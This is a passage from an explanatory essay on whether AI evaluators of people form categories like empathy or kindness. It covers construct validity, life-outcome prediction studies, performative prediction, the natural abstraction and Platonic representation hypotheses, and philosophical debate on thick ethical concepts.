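The algorithm's scores were a good measure of future cost but a poor measure of need. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a score measures what its users intend it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and say developers have to support it with several kinds of evidence. They also want scores to be reliable, so that similar inputs give similar results at different times. One of their examples is Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience. A model that inferred teachers' effectiveness from their students' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

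A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity. Applied to the hospital's empathy score, they would lead to questions such as these:

- Face validity: do the scores look plausible to people who know the staff?
- Content validity: has the hospital said which meaning of empathy it is using, and do the indicators cover that meaning and nothing else?
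- Convergent validity: do the scores broadly agree with other measures of empathy that have already held up under testing?
- Discriminant validity: do the scores also track something they shouldn't, such as a nurse's accent?
- Predictive validity: do they predict related facts that didn't go into the score, such as whether patients ask for the same nurse again?
- Hypothesis validity: do they support what researchers expect of empathy, for example that exhausted staff show less of it?
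- Consequential validity: what does using the scores do to the hospital, and does anyone want that result?

Predictive validity in this sense differs from accuracy on the target. The health care algorithm predicted cost accurately, but Jacobs and Wallach count it as failing on predictive validity because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues, by contrast, that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as reliable and well measured, and that the real fault was ethical, because cost is not an adequate substitute for need when people have unequal access to care. The disagreement seems to be partly about how thorough a conventional check is. A developer who compared the predictions only with the next year's bills would have found nothing wrong, but one who compared them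 with blood pressure readings would have found the gap, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Somebody first has to decide, though, that blood pressure is a better guide than bills to what the programme is for, and validity tests can't settle that.

### How predictable lives are

Machine learning is also far from predicting most social outcomes perfectly. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams of researchers used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes, including layoffs, job training and evictions. The organisers withheld some of the answers to test the predictions. Some teams started from social theory, and others gave their algorithms as many variables as they could. *LifeSentence* reports that even sophisticated machine learning did not predict the outcomes well.

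The usual yardstick in such contests is R², which equals

1 − (the model's squared error / the squared error from predicting the average for everyone).

A score of 0 means the model predicts no better than the average, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that these scores are hard to compare between outcomes because some outcomes are more common than others. In the training data, 23% of families had experienced job training and only 6% had experienced eviction. Simple accuracy would be even more misleading, because a model that predicted no evictions would be right for 94% of those families without finding anyone who needed help.

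Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a study that had followed them for decades to learn why such predictions fail (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They concluded that the causes they found may apply broadly, beyond this one dataset.

Newer models do better, at least on some outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues reported that life2vec, using registry data on six million Danes, predicted deaths more accurately than earlier methods given the same records. LifeSentence needed data on far fewer people because it was built on a language model that already contained information about jobs, schools and illnesses. Its developers turned the histories of 65,606 people in a German survey into short descriptions of events, and trained the model on 80% of them. On the rest, it identified the type of the next event 61.6% of the time,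 compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. The gap was much wider when the models also had to predict the person's age at the event. XGBoost was then right 15.0% of the time, less than half as often as LifeSentence.

LifeSentence did much better on some kinds of event than on others. When the researchers inserted an event from someone else's life into a person's history, the model nearly always detected it if it concerned schooling or military service. Marriages and divorces were the hardest to detect. Institutions set the timetable for school and military service, but not for divorce. This is discouraging for the hospital, because how well colleagues get on over five years is probably more like a marriage than a school timetable.

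LifeSentence also reproduced the drop in women's incomes after childbirth, although it wasn't trained with any explicit rule to do so. The developers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of this came from the German data and how much from stereotypes in the language model's earlier training text. The same doubt would apply if a similar model turned out to rely on empathy as a predictor.

*Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education. The models' predictions were close to, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessments. The researchers caution that the result may not carry over to today's pupils, and that successful prediction doesn't explain which features of the essays were responsible. We therefore can't conclude that the models detected anything like diligence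 or kindness.

### Whether traits add anything

A trait may correlate with an outcome and still be useless to an evaluator that has other information. Suppose work records correlate with colleagues' later wellbeing at 0.4, and empathy scores correlate with it at 0.3. On their own, the records explain 16% of the variation in wellbeing and the empathy scores 9%. If a and b are these two correlations and r is the correlation between records and empathy scores, the share that both explain together is

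R² = (a² + b² − 2abr) / (1 − r²).

If the records and the empathy scores are unrelated, together they explain 25% of the variation. If they correlate at 0.5, the total is about 17%, so empathy adds roughly one percentage point to what the records explain alone. At 0.75, empathy adds nothing, even though empathetic people still have happier colleagues.

Life2vec predicted answers to personality questions with modest success, which suggests that life records contain some information about personality. But that experiment did not use personality to predict anything else, and LifeSentence has no personality scores among its inputs. So we can't learn from either model whether knowing that someone is kind would improve a forecast of their life when the evaluator already knows their history.

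How much an AI knows about a person can affect whether it uses our categories. A manager who has met an applicant for half an hour may need a summary such as "empathetic" because she knows little else. An AI with twenty years of detailed records might predict just as well without forming that summary, even if empathy is real and important.

### When good outcomes go together

The example of Ana, Ben and Cy may exaggerate the problem. In real life, a person whose colleagues like working with them may also keep their job, earn a steady income and repay their debts. If most good outcomes go together, one set of traits could predict them all, and the designers' choice of outcome would hardly matter.

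We can test this reply on the invented weights. In a large workforce where the three qualities vary equally and are uncorrelated, the wellbeing score and the income score would correlate at only 0.49. If every pair of qualities correlated at 0.5, the two scores would correlate at 0.83, which most people would call close agreement. But even at 0.83, if the scores followed a bell curve and the hospital promoted the top 3%, the two scores' lists would share only about half their names.

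The health care experiment shows the same pattern in real data. The three retrained algorithms made highly correlated predictions, and each predicted the outcomes it had not trained on reasonably well. Patients in the cost predictor's top group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, and those in the chronic-conditions predictor's top group for 12.1%. Yet the share of Black patients was nearly twice as high in the second group. The reply is right about averages over a whole population but fails when an evaluator has to pick a few people from the top, as many employers and hospitals do.

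The hospital may not even be able to tell from its data which of two similar rankings is better. Suppose its wellbeing score correlates with actual wellbeing at 0.4. A rival score that correlates with the first at 0.83, and has no other connection with wellbeing, would correlate with wellbeing at 0.33. The two scores would explain 16% and 11% of the variation in wellbeing. A small hospital could easily fail to detect that difference, even though switching scores would change half the promotions.

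Correlations between outcomes are a better reason to expect evaluators to share categories than to expect them to share rankings. Three evaluators that separately predict wellbeing, income and debt repayment might all find empathy, contribution and consistency somewhat useful, even if they disagree about whom to promote.

### When the score changes the person

All of this assumes that people stay the same while evaluators study them. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term *looping effects* for cases when people react to a classification and so change what it describes. A nurse who learns that the hospital considers her cold may withdraw from her patients or work hard to prove the hospital wrong. If enough nurses react the same way, "cold" will come to describe a different kind of person.

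In machine learning, a prediction is *performative* if making it influences the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes both predictions that fulfil themselves and predictions that make themselves wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give traffic forecasts as an example of the second kind, since drivers who hear about a jam can take another road. A prediction influences the outcome only if somebody sees it and acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) seems to go too far in claiming that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. For example, LifeSentence's predictions about Germans whose lives the survey had already recorded changed nothing for those people.

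The direction of the effect depends on how people act on the predictions. In an example from *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), school counsellors may give extra attention to students with low predicted chances of success. If the attention works, it makes those predictions false. Employers often do the opposite and invest in people who already have high scores.

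Suppose the hospital gives a mentor to every new nurse whose predicted chance of becoming a good colleague is above 50%. Of the nurses with a mentor, 80% become good colleagues, compared with 40% of those without one, and their character makes no difference. One evaluator gives Ana an 80% chance and Ben 40%, and another reverses these numbers. Whichever evaluator the hospital uses, its percentages will be right, because its predictions determine who gets a mentor. The evaluators in the earlier example disagreed because they had different targets, but these two rank people in opposite ways even though they have the same target and are equally accurate.

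Economists recognised this difficulty long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people respond to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still come true. For example, if a forecast of p makes the chance of an event 0.3 + 0.5p, a forecast of 0.6 is correct. Their proofs relied on outcomes changing smoothly with the forecast. That assumption fails if a nurse gets a mentor when the forecast is 51% but not when it is 50%.

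Perdomo proved that forecasters can efficiently find *calibrated* predictions even without that condition. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. But he also showed that calibrated predictions can have a large error. In his example, the chance of an event is always within one percentage point of the forecast, and slightly closer to 50%. A forecaster that alternates at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, yet its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. Always forecasting 0% or always forecasting 100% would reduce the error to 0.01, because the forecast would make the outcome nearly certain. Someone who looked only at the calibrated forecaster's record might think that it had no influence on events and was good at predicting them.

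So an evaluator can become more accurate by making people more predictable, which may not be good for them. In Perdomo's example, predicting near-certain failure is as accurate as predicting near-certain success.

People can also change the indicators without changing the quality they are meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe how schools responded to the teacher-effectiveness scores by manipulating them and teaching to the test. This illustrates *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful when people make it a target. Nurses could similarly learn which phrases raise an empathy score. Such gaming makes a score less accurate, unlike the work of the mentors, who made the hospital's predictions come true.

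The hospital could check for self-fulfilling predictions by hiding the scores of a random half of new nurses from managers and assigning their mentors by lottery. If the scores predicted nothing in that half, the mentors would explain the scores' apparent accuracy. Earlier records could not show this, because every nurse with a high score also had a mentor.

This makes independent evaluators harder to find, because even records of what people did may reflect earlier judgements. Suppose hospitals spend twenty years promoting staff with high empathy scores. In their employment records, people who behave empathetically will then tend to earn more and stay longer. An AI that learned only from those records, without ratings or reviews, could correctly find that such behaviour predicts success. It would seem to confirm the managers' view of empathy independently, even though their promotions produced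 the pattern.

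## Whether different learners form the same categories

An AI that learns from records shaped by managers' promotion decisions may simply learn the managers' categories. But some categories could be so useful for prediction that any capable learner would form them, whoever kept the records. The AI researcher John Wentworth has proposed a general version of this idea, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*.

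AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, breaks the hypothesis into several claims. The first is that the world abstracts well, so most of a thing's detail makes no difference to anything far away. A full description of a wheel would need over 10^26 numbers, but a few, such as those for its shape and rotation, are enough to work out how it affects the rest of a car. Another is that different minds will converge on such summaries because they are the most efficient way to keep track of what matters. A third is that humans already use approximately these summaries.

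"Far away" includes distance along a chain of causes. A patient who went home three weeks ago is far from the nurse who looked after him. The corridor she took that morning no longer affects him, but her noticing that he was too frightened to ask about his medicine may still. If a few qualities of nurses account for most of these lasting effects, a learner could predict patients' recoveries better by representing those qualities, under whatever labels.

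John Maxwell has suggested separating the claim that there is one natural set of abstractions from the weaker claim that there is a fairly small pool of useful ones, from which learners may choose differently. If only the weaker claim is true, an AI could probably find empathy in the pool and still use a different abstraction.

### Natural latents

A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe, so a construct such as empathy is one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ "natural" for two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

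- Mediation: once we know Λ, knowing X₁ no longer helps us predict X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature is their standard example. If a gas has settled down, we can measure its temperature in either of two separate regions and get the same answer. Once we know the temperature, the positions of the molecules in one region don't help us predict those in the other. An earlier online essay, also called *Natural Latents*, uses a looser form of redundancy for cases with many observations. It requires only that we can recover the latent after dropping any one observation.

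Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can calculate her latent from any such latent Bob might use if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because Bob's latent must account for everything one observation reveals about the other. If each observation alone reveals Alice's latent, then Bob's latent must contain that information. Naturalness is also necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing from hearing it again. Alice could then calculate her latent only if X₁ alone reveals it. Bob could equally have used X₂, so X₂ alone must reveal it too.

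Bob's lazy choice also shows a limit to what the theorem guarantees. A system that memorised a nurse's entire first year would contain the information needed to calculate her empathy, but it might not use empathy as a category. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, since a natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation. That argument is weaker for an AI that can store twenty years of detailed records. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and divide the data into observations in the same way, which may not be true of evaluators with different records.

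### From single acts to character

Let X₁ and X₂ be a nurse's first and second years on the ward, and let the latent be her empathy. Mediation almost certainly fails, because her supervisor, rank and bad back may also stay the same from one year to the next. Her first year would therefore help us predict her second even if we knew exactly how empathetic she was.

In the pipe argument, only Bob's latent has to satisfy mediation. If either year alone is enough to work out the nurse's empathy, any evaluator that fully explains the connection between the two years has the information to calculate her empathy, as well as her rank and the state of her back. So the important condition for a trait is redundancy, and psychologists have argued for decades about something very similar.

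In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed research on how well people's questionnaire answers, or their behaviour in one situation, predicted their behaviour in another. The correlations rarely exceeded about 0.3, and he concluded that broad traits explain much less than psychologists had assumed. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act, like a single exam question, is a poor measure of a person. When he averaged people's behaviour over many days, the averages were much more stable.

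The arithmetic supports Epstein. Suppose any two episodes from a nurse's work, scored for empathy, correlate at r = 0.2 across the staff. The average of n episodes then has a reliability of

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

which for 20 episodes is 20 × 0.2 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 0.83. This is the correlation we should expect between the average of 20 episodes and the average of 20 others. To check it, put the scores on a scale where each episode has a variance of 1. The sum of 20 episodes has a variance of 20 + 20 × 19 × 0.2 = 96, two such sums have a covariance of 20 × 20 × 0.2 = 80, and 80 / 96 is 0.83. The accidents of particular days partly cancel out, while whatever the episodes have in common accumulates.

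Mischel was still right that traits predict single acts poorly. In this example, even someone who knew each nurse's trait exactly could predict a given episode with a correlation of only √0.2, or about 0.45, which leaves 80% of the variation unexplained. A manager learns very little about a nurse from one incident, but an evaluator with a long record may know her quite well.

The same contrast appears in the mathematics of natural latents. The earlier *Natural Latents* essay points out that two flips of a coin of unknown bias have no natural latent to a good approximation, because two flips can't pin down the bias. Batches of 1,000 flips pin it down much better. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that someone who has seen one such batch would have, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in a second batch. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty.

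Judging a trait reliably takes a longer record than the figure of 0.83 might suggest. Suppose the category is simply whether a nurse is more or less empathetic than average, and scores follow a bell curve. If each half of her record contains 20 episodes, the two halves will give different verdicts on about 19% of nurses, and someone who has seen one half will have an average of 0.57 bits of uncertainty about the verdict from the other. Wentworth and Lorell's general bound on the error is twice that, which tells us nothing here because a yes-or-no category contains at most one bit. With 1,000 episodes in each half, the disagreement falls to about 3% and the uncertainty to about 0.09 bits. A system that reads shift logs and messages could see a thousand episodes of someone's work, though few managers do.

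The latent is the underlying tendency, not the exact average of the record. Someone who knows a nurse's exact average over 20 episodes and her scores in 19 of them can calculate the twentieth, so the exact average contains details of individual episodes that no other part of the record reveals. The essay makes this point about rolls of a die.

Averaging also recovers only what the episodes have in common, so the result depends on which episodes are averaged. Suppose two episodes with patients correlate at 0.2, and so do two episodes with colleagues, but an episode with a patient and one with a colleague correlate at only 0.05. The average of 20 episodes with patients would then correlate with the average of 20 with colleagues at about 0.21, and averaging more episodes could not raise this above 0.25. An evaluator that learned from patients' complaints and another that learned from staff messages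 would each find a stable trait. Engineers might call both traits "empathy", although the two would be largely different.

Mischel later argued, with Yuichi Shoda, that people are often consistent in how their behavior varies with the situation. A doctor might, for example, be reliably gentle with frightened patients and sharp with demanding ones. Averaging the doctor's behavior across patients hides this pattern. A learner with enough data on each kind of situation could represent the pattern and make better predictions, so a more capable evaluator might have less use for everyday traits.

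### What neural networks have in common

Researchers can apply these conditions to real systems only indirectly, by comparing what the systems have learned. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite the proposal as evidence that modern networks largely develop the same concepts.

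Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia to test whether vision and language models treat the same things as similar. A network turns each picture or caption into a long list of numbers, its *representation*. For each picture, the researchers found the ten other pictures with the closest representations in a vision model. They then found the ten captions closest to that picture's caption in a language model, and counted how many of these captions belonged to the ten pictures. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

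This result depends on the measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that two things inflate global similarity. On many global measures, networks with longer lists of numbers look more alike, even if the numbers are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deep networks more chances to match by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above the level expected from shuffled pairs.

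They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common global measure, linear CKA, compares the similarities among all the items at once. Its scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction, but at only 0.45 afterwards. The correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. So after the correction, the trend towards agreement holds mainly for neighbours.

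In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the neighbours show detailed agreement. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest make up about 1%, so two pictures of cars may be neighbours just because there is nothing closer. They enlarged the collection to as many as 15 million. The vision model could then find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car. The share of matching neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, overlapped by 35% to 62% on the larger collections.

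When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of each collection, the agreement between pictures and text held steady at every collection size. They conclude that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is really agreement on broad categories. Both kinds of model separate cars from elephants, but they arrange the cars differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap only up to about 100 to 250 words, so a lack of detail in the captions can't fully explain it. Contrary to the expected trend, recent language models that scored higher on reasoning tests did not match vision models correspondingly better.

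*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, by You, Jang and colleagues (2026), raises a different problem with the corrected results. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so comparing the two measures changes both properties at once. The researchers therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they joined all 1,024 items into the tree with the shortest total length, then counted the links that two networks' trees shared. The overlap exceeded chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally grew with model size.

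You and colleagues also required the shared links to have similar lengths. Under a rule that gives a link just under 40% credit if its two lengths differ by 10%, the scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their previous level. Under a stricter rule, they fell to less than 6%. The researchers acknowledge that some fall was inevitable, but the advantage of larger models also faded. This is good evidence that networks agree much more about which things go together than about how far apart they are. It is weaker evidence of global agreement, because a tree like this always links each item to its nearest neighbour, which makes at least half of the links local. The collection was also the same small one that Koepke and colleagues criticise.

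This pattern may arise because models find the same attributes in things but weight them differently. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that every object has a short list of attributes that is the same for all models, while each model's training determines how much each attribute counts. Two strong models would then roughly agree on which objects are neighbours, meaning that they share many attributes, but not on the distances between them. When the researchers extracted such attributes from models' internal activity, the attributes often matched better across models than the original representations did.

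If people's qualities work the same way, two evaluators could both represent a nurse as patient and unpunctual and still rank her differently. Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models agree more about common words than about rare ones, and they attribute this to the amount of training data. Models would then agree more about "kind" than about "magnanimous".

None of these experiments involved judgements of people, so they can only suggest what to expect from the hospital's evaluators. An evaluator that watched video of the wards and another that read patients' letters might agree about which nurses neglect their patients, but disagree about which of two good nurses is more attentive. Two language models would probably agree in more detail, though partly because they were trained on similar text.

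Two learners' representations can also match without our knowing what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "dogs or badly lit horses" and is always correct. Similarly, two evaluators might each have an internal state that is active both for empathetic nurses and for nurses who write warm emails. Even if the two states matched perfectly, we might not know whether they represent empathy or warm writing.

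Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of a system uses a state. The hospital's engineers could rewrite a nurse's emails in a colder style, leave the rest of her file unchanged, and see whether her predicted effect on patients changes.

### Agreement under pressure

Shared circumstances could explain all this agreement without natural abstractions. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, the May 2026 essay that compares sharks with dolphins, argues that the main shared circumstance is limited memory and computing power, which makes summaries that compress data well useful to every learner. The author would expect aliens to form concepts of arithmetic and solid objects, and perhaps of smiles and promises if they studied Earth. On this view, natural latents are one important source of convergence, but they don't determine which abstractions a particular learner will use or whether those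 abstractions would survive a change in its training.

Someone who searches for images that people and a classifier categorise differently can find, for example, a slightly altered apple that the classifier mistakes for a toaster. The essay describes how Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to be consistent. The new classifiers were much harder to fool, and the alterations that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, turning an elephant into a dinosaur involved colouring it green and adding spikes. The human-like categories could be learned from the images all along, but the classifiers needed a particular kind of training to learn them.

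An evaluator of people could have the same weakness, and the hospital might not notice it in ordinary use. Suppose the AI's empathy score correlates at 0.9 with the judgement of experienced managers, and both follow a bell curve. If the hospital hires the best of 1,000 applicants according to the AI, it can expect someone about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the AI's score and 2.9 on the managers' judgement, so it loses very little by relying on the AI. But the hospital calculated that correlation from ordinary applicants. If an applicant's software tries a million versions of a cover letter and keeps the highest-scoring one, the result may be unlike anything in the hospital's data, and the managers might find it bizarre.

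One reader of the essay doubted that natural and convergent abstractions differ at all. The reader argued that if learners need to share only the pressures to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, practically every learner faces them, so whatever they converge on deserves to be called natural. The classifiers partly answer this objection, since both the old and the new ones faced those pressures but only the new ones formed categories close to ours. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that the old classifiers were worse learners. Real animals see the same kinds of things, such as apples, from both near and far.

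Another reader argued that whether things form a cluster depends on how we describe them. Colours that are close together in red, green and blue values may be further apart in hue, saturation and lightness. Similarly, nurses who look alike by number of complaints may look different by complaints per patient. A defender of the natural abstraction research replied that the research relies on information theory, which doesn't depend on the choice of scales. If the data come from two distinct groups, a smooth distortion of the axes can hide the clusters from the eye, but a good enough statistical analysis could still recover the groups. The reader who raised the objection wasn't convinced that this gives us objectively best categories. Even if it does, the argument covers only different descriptions of the same data. If the records leave out complaints, no analysis of them can recover a distinction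 that depends on complaints.

### What people care about

In the comments, one reader suggested that our moral instincts are adaptations to life as intelligent social primates who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Different human cultures could then share an idea of goodness that intelligent ants would lack. Another commenter replied that instincts and concepts are different. People understand selfishness and altruism without being completely selfish or completely altruistic, and an AI could likewise use empathy as a category without having any.

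The reader who questioned the distinction between natural and convergent abstractions guessed that the human concept of "good" is not a natural abstraction, but allowed that it might be one for a system that has to predict humans. An AI that judges people is such a system. If nurses resent colleagues they consider unfair, an AI that predicts how well a ward will get along needs to know what those nurses consider unfair, even if nothing else depends on it. The category would then be useful only where people think in those terms, and nurses at another hospital might have a different idea of fairness.

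A related distinction is between human values and the things they are about. AISafety.info considers it unlikely that any specific moral outlook, such as the virtue ethics of ancient Athens, is a natural abstraction, but plausible that some of the inputs to human values are. When someone judges a nurse, the inputs might include whether a patient is in pain, whether the nurse promised to come back, and whether she did. If she broke her promise because she was helping someone sicker, two evaluators could agree on every input and still disagree about whether that counts against her, because that is a question of values.

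Wentworth's personal estimate was originally about a 70% chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things humans care about are natural abstractions. He later raised it to at least 85%. He is less certain about human values themselves, mainly because they can vary widely between cultures.

Wentworth doesn't regard every cultural difference as evidence against the hypothesis, though. People who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, but they will immediately recognise it as a distinct kind of thing when they first see it. An AI that studied millions of working lives might similarly distinguish kinds of colleague for which no language has a word. Wentworth expects that people could learn most such concepts, except perhaps those of systems with enough computing power to handle abstractions that don't fit in a human brain.

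## Whether an outsider could learn evaluative words such as "kind"

Even if people could learn most of an AI's concepts, an AI might not be able to learn human concepts like "kind" and "selfish", which describe people and judge them at the same time. Some philosophers argue that nobody could work out from neutral facts alone where such a word applies. If they are right, an evaluator that knew only neutral facts about what people did would never arrive at the concept of kindness, however capable it was. Finding kindness among an AI's metrics would then be strong evidence that the AI got the concept from us.

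### Thick and thin concepts

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term *thick concept* in 1985 for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as kind, selfish and cruel. *Thin* concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate with little or no description. If a manager says only that a nurse behaved badly, we learn almost nothing about what she did, but if he says she was selfish, we learn that she put herself ahead of others in some way.

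A thick concept can carry values that an outsider rejects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "lewd" and "chaste" as examples. Many people avoid these words because they reject the sexual morality behind them. They can agree that something was an overt sexual display without condemning it. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that avoiding a word doesn't change whether it applies. Someone who hates the word "prune" may say "dried plum", but it is still a prune. In her view, an act that causes offence by showing a lack of respect is rude, and calling it rude condemns it. Her critics reply that by the same reasoning, anyone who noticed an overt sexual display would have to condemn it.

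Words used to praise employees can also depend on an outlook. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, industriousness seems to count as a good quality only within something like the Protestant work ethic. If a nurse reports a surgeon's errors to a regulator, her managers may call her disloyal, while her patients call her courageous. An evaluator that learned from the managers and one that learned from the patients would then use different constructs for the same act.

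### McDowell's argument

In 1981 John McDowell argued against the view that a value judgement has two separable parts, a sensitivity to some neutral feature of the world and an attitude towards that feature. On the simplest version of this view, "tactful" means having a certain neutral feature and being good because of it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- If we could split an evaluative concept into an approval (or disapproval) and a neutral description that fits exactly the same cases, then someone could learn exactly where the concept applies without understanding the approval.
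- Nobody could learn where it applies without understanding the approval.
- Therefore, we can't split the concept in this way.

The first premise is hard to deny. If "chaste" applied to exactly the acts that fit some neutral description, an outsider could apply the word correctly by learning only that description.

To support the second, McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who tries to predict how its members will apply their word for that virtue to new cases. The outsider doesn't have to share their admiration, but McDowell thinks he must at least try to make sense of it. Williams similarly thought that an anthropologist would have to grasp the point of the word in imagination. R. M. Hare disagreed, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reports. He thought an outsider could predict the word's use by noticing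 how new cases resemble old ones. McDowell's followers answer that the resemblances are evaluative, so an outsider would miss them.

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, points out that McDowell was discussing all value concepts, thin as well as thick. He wanted to undermine the idea that each must correspond to some neutral category, whether or not that category is part of the word's meaning. This broader question is the one that matters for machines, because a machine could use a neutral pattern that no dictionary mentions. People used the word "water" correctly for thousands of years before anyone knew that water is H₂O.

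### Shapelessness

An evaluative concept is *shapeless* if the things it applies to share no pattern we could state in neutral terms. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes two standard examples. Margaret Little observes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not. She thinks we can't say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin describes a child who desperately wants chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but it can be kind if the chocolate may rot her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder despite that risk. Further facts could keep changing the verdict indefinitely.

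Kindness can be shapeless and still depend on the facts. Most philosophers accept that two acts can't differ in kindness unless they also differ in some neutral respect, but verdicts can satisfy this condition without following any pattern. Suppose we describe every act by thirty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient was in pain and whether the nurse was in a hurry. This gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible descriptions. If we tossed a coin for each description to choose between "kind" and "not kind", acts with the same description would always get the same verdict. But a learner who had seen a million of these verdicts would know less than 0.1% of them and could only guess at the rest. If a short rule had produced the verdicts instead, a few hundred examples might be enough to learn it.

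### Learning a word from a limited number of cases

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) argues that moral words can't work like the coin-toss list. Children hear people call a limited number of acts kind, then apply the word to new acts much as everyone else does. They couldn't learn to do this if kind acts had nothing in common. Neutral facts also affect our verdicts. In one of the paper's examples, we hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result.

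Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, concludes that they give no compelling reason to reject shapelessness. One could reply to them that the pattern depends on reactions the learners already share. Children can learn "tasty" from a few meals because they can taste food, although tasty foods may have nothing in common that a chemist would notice. Similarly, a child who learns "kind" already knows what it is like to be hurt, left out and comforted.

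This reply explains how children can learn a word without finding a simple neutral pattern, but it doesn't show that there is no neutral pattern. Tongues and brains are part of the world too, so a machine with a good enough model of the human tongue could predict which dishes people will call tasty without enjoying any of them. The pattern it used might be too complicated to put into words, but Väyrynen notes that such complexity doesn't establish shapelessness, which is supposed to mean that no neutral pattern exists even in principle. Large neural networks are good at learning patterns that nobody can put into words, so the argument from children's learning gives some reason to think a machine could learn "kind". It doesn't show how much the machine would first need to know about human reactions.

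### Partly descriptive meanings

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, accept McDowell's claim that we can't tell exactly where a word like "courageous" applies without making some evaluations. They deny that this prevents us from splitting the concept into a description and an evaluation, because the description might only partly determine where the word applies.

One of their examples is "selfish" as a criticism of acts. In their analysis, a selfish act is wrong because of something about how it favours the agent's happiness over other people's, but the meaning of the word doesn't specify what. A strict impartialist would call it selfish to choose 10 units of happiness for yourself over 11 for others. Someone who thinks we may favour ourselves to some extent would object only if others lost much more, such as when you choose 10 for yourself over 1,000 for them. These two people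 share the concept of selfishness but disagree about what makes acts wrong.

Elstein and Hurka's analysis of virtues also includes an evaluation within the description. Courage involves accepting harm, or the risk of it, for goods that outweigh it. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because they died to preserve Greek civilisation, while someone who lets a robber kill him over a nickel is foolhardy. To tell these cases apart, we have to know what the goals are worth, but we can judge that without using the concept of courage.

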